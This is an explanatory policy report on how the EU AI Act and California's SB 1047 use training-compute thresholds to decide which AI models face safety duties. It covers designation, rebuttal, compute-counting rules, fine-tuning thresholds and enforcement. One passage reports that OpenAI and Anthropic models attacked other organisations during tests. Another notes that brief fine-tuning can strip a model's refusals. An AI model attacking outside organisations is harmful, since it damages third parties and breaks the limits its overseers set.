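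It is debatable whether reach alone should be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that a widely used model can cause harm without being especially capable. For example, a slight political bias in a chatbot might hardly affect one user but could shift public debate if millions use it. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly present already. They propose that providers above certain sizes report their monthly user numbers.

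Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account. Recital 111 supports this view by treating a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A company whose model is widely used but lacks those capabilities could use that definition to challenge a designation, and it isn't clear whether the challenge would succeed.

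Designating a model because of its capabilities is likely to be less controversial. The European Commission says in an FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. It could use these criteria to designate a relatively small model that can carry out long computer tasks without supervision.

Under Article 52, the scientific panel can also prompt a designation with a "qualified alert". Providers don't have to report models below the compute threshold, so someone else has to spot an unusually capable one. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

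A provider that disagrees with a designation under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. In that case, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

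| How the model enters the class | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment after six months, for new reasons |
| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition | No reassessment procedure |

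The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A company that builds products on someone else's model could then check the model's status without estimating its compute.

### A fixed number for a moving standard

The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone changes it, but the European Commission's guidelines state that the level of "high-impact capabilities" it is meant to indicate will change as capabilities increase. A new model in 2026 could therefore fail to qualify as one of the most advanced even if it had the same abilities as a model that qualified in 2024.

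A newcomer that trained a model in 2026 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would probably build a more capable model than Meta did, because it could draw on two more years of research. Its model would probably also be further behind the leaders than Meta's was in 2024, since some developers have now passed 10^26. The presumption applies equally to both models, but the newer one fits the Act's own definition of a model with systemic risk less well, despite being more capable.

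As leading developers use more compute, the threshold therefore includes more models that don't meet the definition. Rebuttal is supposed to correct this, but the Act reserves it for exceptional cases. If most models slightly above 10^25 are well behind the leaders, most of their providers have a reasonable case, and rebuttals become routine. Each provider has to prepare evidence and comply in the meantime, and the Commission has to write a reasoned decision for each case. For a small company, this work could be a considerable part of the burden the threshold was meant to spare it.

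Article 52 also has no reassessment procedure for a model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since been overtaken. The provider makes its rebuttal at notification, and reassessment every six months is available only for models designated under Annex XIII. It is therefore unclear how an overtaken model leaves the systemic-risk class, even though the standard for new models changes over time.

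The fixed number still has some merit, because a model doesn't become safer when better ones are released. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, though it might be less dangerous if society has adapted, for instance through better screening of DNA orders. A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt new models with the same dangerous ability. The 10^25 threshold is therefore a poor match for the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it somewhat better fits a concern about absolute danger, which that definition leaves out.

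### The dispute over raising the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold, while more efficient hardware can justify raising it, because more developers can then afford to exceed a fixed threshold without catching up with the leaders. The article doesn't specify how to weigh these two reasons.

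It is also unclear how strong the duty is. "Shall" expresses an obligation, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review. In its guidelines, the Commission says it is "empowered" to adopt such acts, and in its questions and answers, it says it "may" update the threshold or add others. One could still argue that a change is necessary, and the Commission must act, if the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

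By July 2025, shortly before the duties started to apply, most of the pressure was to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Both had opposed the tier in 2023, so a higher threshold would give them part of what they had wanted then. The Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting on 18 September.

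Some experts known for their concern about AI risk also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning. According to Bertuzzi, they wanted to combine a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already lets providers rebut the presumption, so they presumably had in mind a different or more usable procedure. Their support suggests that people who favour strict rules for the most advanced models can also think 10^25 is out of date, since the AI Office has less time for the leading models if it must also oversee models well behind the frontier.

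Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, would remove the presumption from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and match the American threshold. This would be less risky for the EU than for a legislature whose law had only a compute test, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model under Annex XIII. But the Commission would lose information, because developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to notify it, and it can't designate a model it doesn't know about. Raising the threshold only for the safety duties, and still requiring notification at 10^25, would avoid much of this problem. The Commission has said that it could introduce additional thresholds, but it isn't clear whether a delegated act could separate notification from the safety duties.

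The Commission has been slow to decide. MLex saw an internal note from early February 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Rules on enforcement procedures came first. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. This order is a little awkward because, if the Commission raised the threshold without developing the other criteria, it would depend more on designation without having made designation easier.

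In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite calls from experts and governments. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market while remaining predictable for companies. Predictability matters because a company planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. But companies also know that the threshold is under review, so leaving it unchanged doesn't give them much certainty.

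EU legislators could have changed the threshold themselves that summer, when they amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. The most significant change in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it since then.

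### Enforcement since August 2026

The threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce Chapter V. Providers had been bound by the duties for a year but could not be fined. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, require safety measures, or have a model withdrawn from the EU market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company that wrongly decides its model is outside the class risks these measures and a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

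The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use its formal powers where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The duty to publish these summaries applies to general-purpose models whether or not they are in the systemic-risk class.

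The Commission did not initially name the recipients. The Swiss financial site cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Both are leading developers whose newest models would be in the class even if the Commission raised the threshold considerably. Classification is harder when a company's models are slightly above 10^25 FLOP but it believes they are no longer among the most advanced, or when models below the threshold may be among the most advanced.

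## How the European Commission counts training compute

When a model is close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its classification can depend on which operations the developer includes in the total. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and the Act's preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. But developers also use compute for trial runs, failed experiments, safety tests and helper models that grade the main model's answers. Without counting rules, two companies could build the same model in the same way and honestly report totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

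The rules for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also explain notification and rebuttal.

### What counts towards 10^25

A provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly helps update its parameters, such as that used for pre-training and fine-tuning.

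Providers count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has generated, if the data isn't publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples they discard. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but counts the compute for all 100.

Discarded samples can make a big difference. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a company has a model with 405 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens, and keeps the best trillion, the writing takes:

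2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That compute is four-fifths of the threshold before the new model's training has started. Counting only the tokens the company kept would give a tenth as much.

When a developer merges models, for example by averaging their parameters, the compute behind all the merged parameters counts. If a company merges two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, though neither original was. Erben and colleagues would also add the models' compute together, counting any shared base model once, but they note that merging usually brings diminishing returns. The sum therefore probably overstates how capable the merged model is.

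They are more lenient about a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing ones. If ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each were combined, the result would count as 10^25 FLOP, the largest single figure, instead of 10^26, the total. They acknowledge that a company could hide compute this way. The Commission's annex has no such exception and counts the compute used to produce existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

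### What a provider can leave out

The annex lists several kinds of compute that a provider needn't include:

- evaluations and red-teaming, which only diagnose the model;
- exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments, where only the researchers' knowledge carries over;
- the training of reward models, which score the main model's answers, and of other auxiliary models;
- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
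- the training of the parent model in distillation;
- repeated calculations that save memory, where chips discard intermediate results and work them out again later.

The following invented company spends 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on a project but has to count only 1.03 × 10^25.

| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2.0 | Yes |
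| Failed experiments | 3.0 | No |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 0.4 | No |

The company is just over the threshold, but under the annex's wording, it appears that publishing its synthetic data would lower its total to 8.3 × 10^24 with no change to the model. The exemption makes sense for developers who download public text and can't tell who or what wrote it, but it is harder to justify for a company that knows exactly how much compute it used to generate its own data. It also gives companies near the threshold a mild incentive to publish their synthetic data.

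Erben and colleagues would leave reusable synthetic data out of the count entirely, arguing that other developers could also train on it, as they could on human-written text. They concede that the Act's preamble supports counting it.

The rules above apply to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. For models not classed as having systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, counting only operations that contribute directly to parameter updates. Generating synthetic data therefore seems to count towards the 10^25 threshold but not the lower threshold of 10^23.

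### Estimating the total from hardware or architecture

A provider may estimate compute from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak achieved. Suppose a company runs 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each has a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10^12 operations), and the company achieves 40 percent of it:

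20,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

The provider knows N and L from its records, but U is harder to measure. If U is 30 percent, the same run comes to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and if it is 50 percent, 5.1 × 10^25. The provider also has to use the chips' peak speed for the precision it trained at, because chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations at every precision equally.

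The alternative is to work from the model's architecture, multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each. For many large language models, this comes to six operations per parameter per token. Some projects need adjustments. When a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, for instance to add image recognition, Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six.

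The two methods can agree closely. In the AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the estimate for one small language model was 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP based on its architecture and 2.1 × 10^22 based on its hardware records. But across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One reason may be that hardware records include everything the chips did. If a chip runs two processes at once, the records can't show how much compute went to each, so a provider may struggle to subtract the work it is allowed to exclude.

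Erben and colleagues therefore wanted providers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A company with estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 and 8.6 × 10^24 would then have a total of just over 10^25. The Commission lets providers choose their method, so this company could report the lower figure if it considered that figure accurate. Requiring both estimates would have made such choices visible, but it would also have added paperwork and meant asking companies for architectural details they prefer to keep secret.

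### A 30 percent error margin

An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The April draft allowed approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent, a limit that would have been hard to meet for a company estimating a run it hadn't started.

If a company estimates that training will use 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 30 percent margin of error, the true figure could be between about 6.0 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25. The company doesn't have to notify the Commission yet, but it must do so if it finds after training that it used 1.05 × 10^25.

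The margin allows for imprecise estimates but doesn't raise the threshold from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25. If an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which should at least make it harder to choose a convenient number within that range.

### The lower threshold of 10^23

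The Commission also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose and are therefore subject to the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright. A model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

This threshold is an interpretation of a sentence in the Act's preamble, which describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on "a large amount of data", but doesn't define "large". In April 2025 the AI Office proposed 10^22 FLOP, based on four models whose training had taken between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

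The Commission raised the figure tenfold after a consultation with hundreds of stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It explained that non-commercial groups, such as academics, had trained some of the draft's example models purely for research, and that these didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The training compute of the eight examples in the final annex ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

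A model with a billion parameters now needs about 17 trillion training tokens to exceed the threshold, compared with 1.7 trillion under the draft. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, this raises the cost of the compute from about $7,000 to $70,000. That is still cheap for a company, but the higher threshold excludes many student and hobby projects.

The type of output matters because compute alone is a poor indicator of generality. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a program that only plays chess. The Commission reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so can usually do a wider range of tasks. It included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual content from a written request.

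The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech generates text and exceeds the threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only do transcription well. The same goes for a model that only writes songs. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The draft guidelines framed the test as formal presumptions that a provider could rebut. The final guidelines call it an "indicative criterion" and, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025), no longer mention presumptions on this point.

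A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, because it doesn't generate language in the ordinary sense. Executive Order 14110 set its lowest threshold, also 10^23 operations, for this kind of model. The EU's test for generality is poorly suited to finding dangerous narrow models, but Chapter V doesn't try to cover them.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

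The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047 would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning instead.

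A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider if it used more than a third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train the model, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company updated all the parameters, it would reach that threshold after training on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Meta used. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the original compute and far below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional.

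The April draft had used a third of the fixed thresholds, whatever the size of the original model. The Commission switched to a proportion because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for companies that modify large models.

The fixed amounts remain as fallbacks when the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for other models. Suppose a startup trains an 8-billion-parameter model, whose original compute it doesn't know and can't estimate, on another trillion tokens. This takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the startup becomes a provider. If it had known that the original took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, its threshold would have been 2.4 × 10^23, well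 above what it used. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause companies that build on its model to become providers when they otherwise wouldn't.

If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider takes on the full safety duties, including notification.

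The final rule leaves a gap for models first trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The first company never crossed the threshold, and the second added only 22 percent of the original compute, so the one-third rule doesn't make it the provider. The draft would have presumed the second company responsible if it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure, but the Commission dropped that provision from its rules on modifiers. The Commission could still argue that the modification was significant, since one third is only indicative, but the second company would have had little warning.

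A more basic problem is that a small amount of compute can change a model a lot. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. The model may not have improved much at other tasks, but a modification aimed at a dangerous skill probably would not need close to a third of the original training compute.

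The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published an external study of another approach, which would use changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model. A behavioural test could pick up a small but important modification. However, a company could apply it only after modifying the model, and many small fine-tuners can't afford the comparisons it requires. A sensible compromise might keep the compute rule for most modifications and use behavioural tests where there is a specific reason for concern.

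### Distillation, reinforcement learning and repeated releases

The exemption for distillation lets a provider leave out the compute used to train the parent model, but apparently not the compute the parent uses to generate private training data. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a 405-billion-parameter parent. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the parent's tokens takes another 8.1 × 10^23. Even if training the parent took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is left out, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^24, far below the systemic-risk threshold. Generating all 15 trillion tokens with the parent would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone would put the small model over the threshold.

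So the rule covers only very extensive distillation. Counting the parent model's training compute as well would make the rule too broad, because a tiny model that learned a little from a large one would be assigned all of the large model's compute. The original RAISE Act addressed distilled models in a separate clause.

The guidelines are less clear about a company that distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason for defining "model" so broadly. On that reading, a small version of a systemic-risk model could count as a systemic-risk model from the start. But the annex's exemption for the parent's training suggests that the small model has its own, much lower total, and the guidelines don't resolve this conflict.

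Another difficulty is whether to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to favour what worked. The attempts can take far more compute than the training. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations, more than 500 times the 10^11 used to train on that move. They would count both, because the moves were useful mainly for training that particular program.

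The Commission's annex probably leads to the same result for the 10^25 threshold, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data, but it doesn't address them directly. It also doesn't make clear whether a provider must count the compute used to run a reward model, as opposed to training it. As companies spend more on reinforcement learning, these omissions could affect a growing share of the total.

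Compute accumulates over a model's life, so a provider that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then updates it twice, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP each time, reaches 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and has to notify the Commission. If the provider instead makes two separate versions from the base model, one for coding and one for conversation, each has used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines don't specify whether to add the versions together. Counting them separately seems fairer, because neither benefits from the other's training, but it lets a company keep a whole family of models just under the threshold.

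The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 to a model's entire lifecycle. Its broad definition of a model includes a provider's later updates in the same lifecycle, so a company could apparently keep improving an old base model and releasing new versions under the later deadline. Under the April draft, a large enough update by the original provider would have counted as a distinct model, which would have limited this advantage.

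## California's SB 1047: from compute or equivalent capability to compute and cost

The European Commission devoted an annex to explaining how to count operations. California's SB 1047 had no counting rules, and the argument over its definition was about the more basic question of whether a count of operations was the right test. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), legislators amended it ten times before passing it on 28 and 29 August. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

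The scope of SB 1047 mattered more than that of Executive Order 14110, which only required reports. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the developer of a covered model to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

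### The first definition: 10^26 operations or similar performance

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", a figure taken from Executive Order 14110. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, and any model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

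Read literally, the words "in 2024" meant that a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2025 didn't meet the compute test. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explained in a footnote that the drafters had meant to delete the words and that Wiener had agreed to do so.

By 16 April, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) again included a date, this time more usefully in the second test instead of the compute test. The second test covered a model trained with so much compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This fixed the level of performance at what 10^26 operations could achieve that year, so the bill would have become stricter as training became more efficient, without being amended. For example, if better methods allowed developers to reach that level with 5 × 10^25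 operations in 2026, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 would be covered.

The April wording was narrower than February's in one respect, because the expected performance now had to result from the amount of compute. A small distilled model that performed as well as the leading models would easily have met the February definition. Under the April text, its developer could have argued that the performance came from the larger model it learned from.

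Neither version was easy to apply. As late as June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the training compute of the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. A company with a model below the threshold would therefore have had to compare it, possibly before training it, with a model that might not exist yet.

The developer of a model that met this broad definition could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, for instance because the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked them. The exemption worked somewhat like the EU's rebuttal, except that the developer certified the result itself, under penalty of perjury. Senators passed the bill 32 to 1 with both the "or" and the exemption in place. Orrick (2024) dates the vote to 21 May.

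### June 2024: "or" becomes "and"

The Assembly version of 5 June kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the test of equivalent performance. To be covered, a model now also had to use compute that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

The June version of the bill no longer covered efficient models like the one in the example above, which used 6 × 10^25 operations and matched the performance of a much larger model. It also no longer covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at low cost. For example, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million would have been covered in May but exempt in June.

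The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, called this change "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He argued that the bill had previously strengthened over time and would now weaken, because falling compute prices would let developers perform more operations before reaching $100 million. He conceded that the practical loss might be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and a developer well behind them could have used the exemption anyway.

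The bill's sponsors may have seen the new condition as a formality. While the definition still included models with similar capabilities, their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, had already described covered models as costing over $100 million to train. Putting that figure in the bill made it a legal condition, which, unlike a description, could do harm if it went out of date.

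The exemption was removed next. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, overstated the problem when it complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but couldn't train it until it knew. By April the exemption was optional, and a developer without one could still train its model if it put the required safeguards in place first. But the Chamber was right that a developer could hardly certify the abilities of a model that didn't exist. On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing and proposed removing the exemption. It added that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them.

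By late June, the bill covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, however capable it was. The developer of a model above both could not avoid coverage by showing that the model was harmless.

| Version | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar expected performance | Always a derivative of the original |
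| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough to expect the performance that 10^26 gave in 2024 | Always a derivative of the original |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | No longer a derivative above 25 percent of the original's compute |
| 18 June, committee amendments | No change | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, final | No change | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |

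### Working out the $100 million

The bill valued compute at "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them. Developers therefore had to use market prices even if they owned their chips or got a large discount from a cloud provider.

To find the cost of 10^26 operations, divide by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that:

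10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

The run costs $100 million if an H100 rents for $1.42 an hour. At $1.80 it costs $126 million and the model is covered, but at $1.40 it costs $98 million and the model is exempt. A difference of a few cents in the average price could determine whether a model just above 10^26 operations was covered, and the bill didn't specify whose average to use.

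The result also depends on how much work each chip does in an hour. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, at the same rent of $1.80 an hour, implies about 39 million chip-hours, so they must have assumed that each chip did nearly twice as much work, as it might at 8-bit precision. On their figures, a model trained with 10^26 operations was already exempt in 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave rough estimates of $70 million, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips, as reported by thezvi. The type of chip could therefore decide whether the bill applied to a model, even though it would not change how dangerous the model was.

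Newer chips raise the break-even rent. Nvidia's B200 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 2,250 teraFLOP per second. At 40 percent of that peak, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 31 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at a rent of $3.24 an hour. If a B200 rented for $2.50 an hour, the same run would cost $77 million, and the effective threshold would rise to the 1.3 × 10^26 operations that $100 million could buy.

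The table below shows how far this could go. The second column starts with an H100 costing $1.80 an hour and running at 40 percent of its peak, and assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, an estimate Heim and Koessler cite. The last column is purely illustrative and shows where the April wording would have put the threshold if the compute developers need to reach the same performance halved every two years.

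| Year | What $100 million buys (operations) | Threshold under the final bill | Threshold under the April wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

In 2024 the compute test is stricter than the cost test. Within about a year the cost test becomes the stricter one, and the 10^26 figure no longer affects which models are covered. By 2030 the thresholds in the two versions of the bill differ by a factor of more than 40. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but the two thresholds move apart as long as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

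This drift suits a law meant to spare small developers. But the bill's list of critical harms suggests that it was also meant to cover dangerous models, and exempt models would have become more capable each year.

### Fine-tuning and the open-model dispute

Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets anyone download a copy and train it further. The developers can't recall those copies or watch what people do with them. A law that puts duties on developers therefore has to specify when a modified copy becomes someone else's responsibility.

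The February and April versions of SB 1047 treated any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model", however extensive the changes. Most of the duties fell on the developer of the original, whose safety protocol had to address the risk of dangerous derivatives. If one company had released a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and another had used 2 × 10^26 more to modify it, the first company would still have been responsible, although the second had used most of the compute.

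The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, which would hinder them from releasing open models. It said liability should rest with the person who meant to do harm. It objected to the shutdown duty on similar grounds, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by limiting that duty to copies the developer controls.

The committee also found a loophole, unrelated to open models, in the bill's treatment of derivatives. Derivatives were exempt from most of the bill, and the definition didn't require a different company to own them. A developer could have trained a model, copied it unchanged to other machines, and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

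The 5 June version added a rule that a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original's training compute. Original developers had to give others enough information to work out whether they had passed that threshold. thezvi, who disliked that day's other changes to the definition, thought this fixed the bill's biggest flaw.

Two weeks later the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. This is 30 percent of the compute used to train an original model with 10^26 operations, close to the old rule, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. A company can apply a fixed figure without knowing how much compute went into the original model. A year later, the European Commission made the opposite switch, from fixed amounts to a proportion.

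The committee doubted its own threshold, under which the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone had added almost a third to its original training. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Unconfirmed leaks suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee wasn't sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across the whole range from that small amount of fine-tuning up to the threshold.

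This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change in behaviour can be a change in tone or format, and fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens won't teach a model much chemistry. It may well be enough to make a model stop refusing, however, and if so, the evidence supports both sides. Open-model developers can fairly say that they can't prevent this. But if responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning, a developer could release a dangerous model whose refusals anyone could remove in an afternoon, and not be responsible for the result. thezvi made this point when he wrote that ending responsibility at the first modification came close to having no rules for open models.

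Wiener's August amendments added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Calvin wrote *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He explained that anyone who spent less than this on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer, and that no agency could change the figure. He added that a company had to count only its own fine-tuning towards the threshold, and not the training other people had already given an open model. The amendments also replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", which partly answered the complaint that nobody can guarantee what strangers will do with a model.

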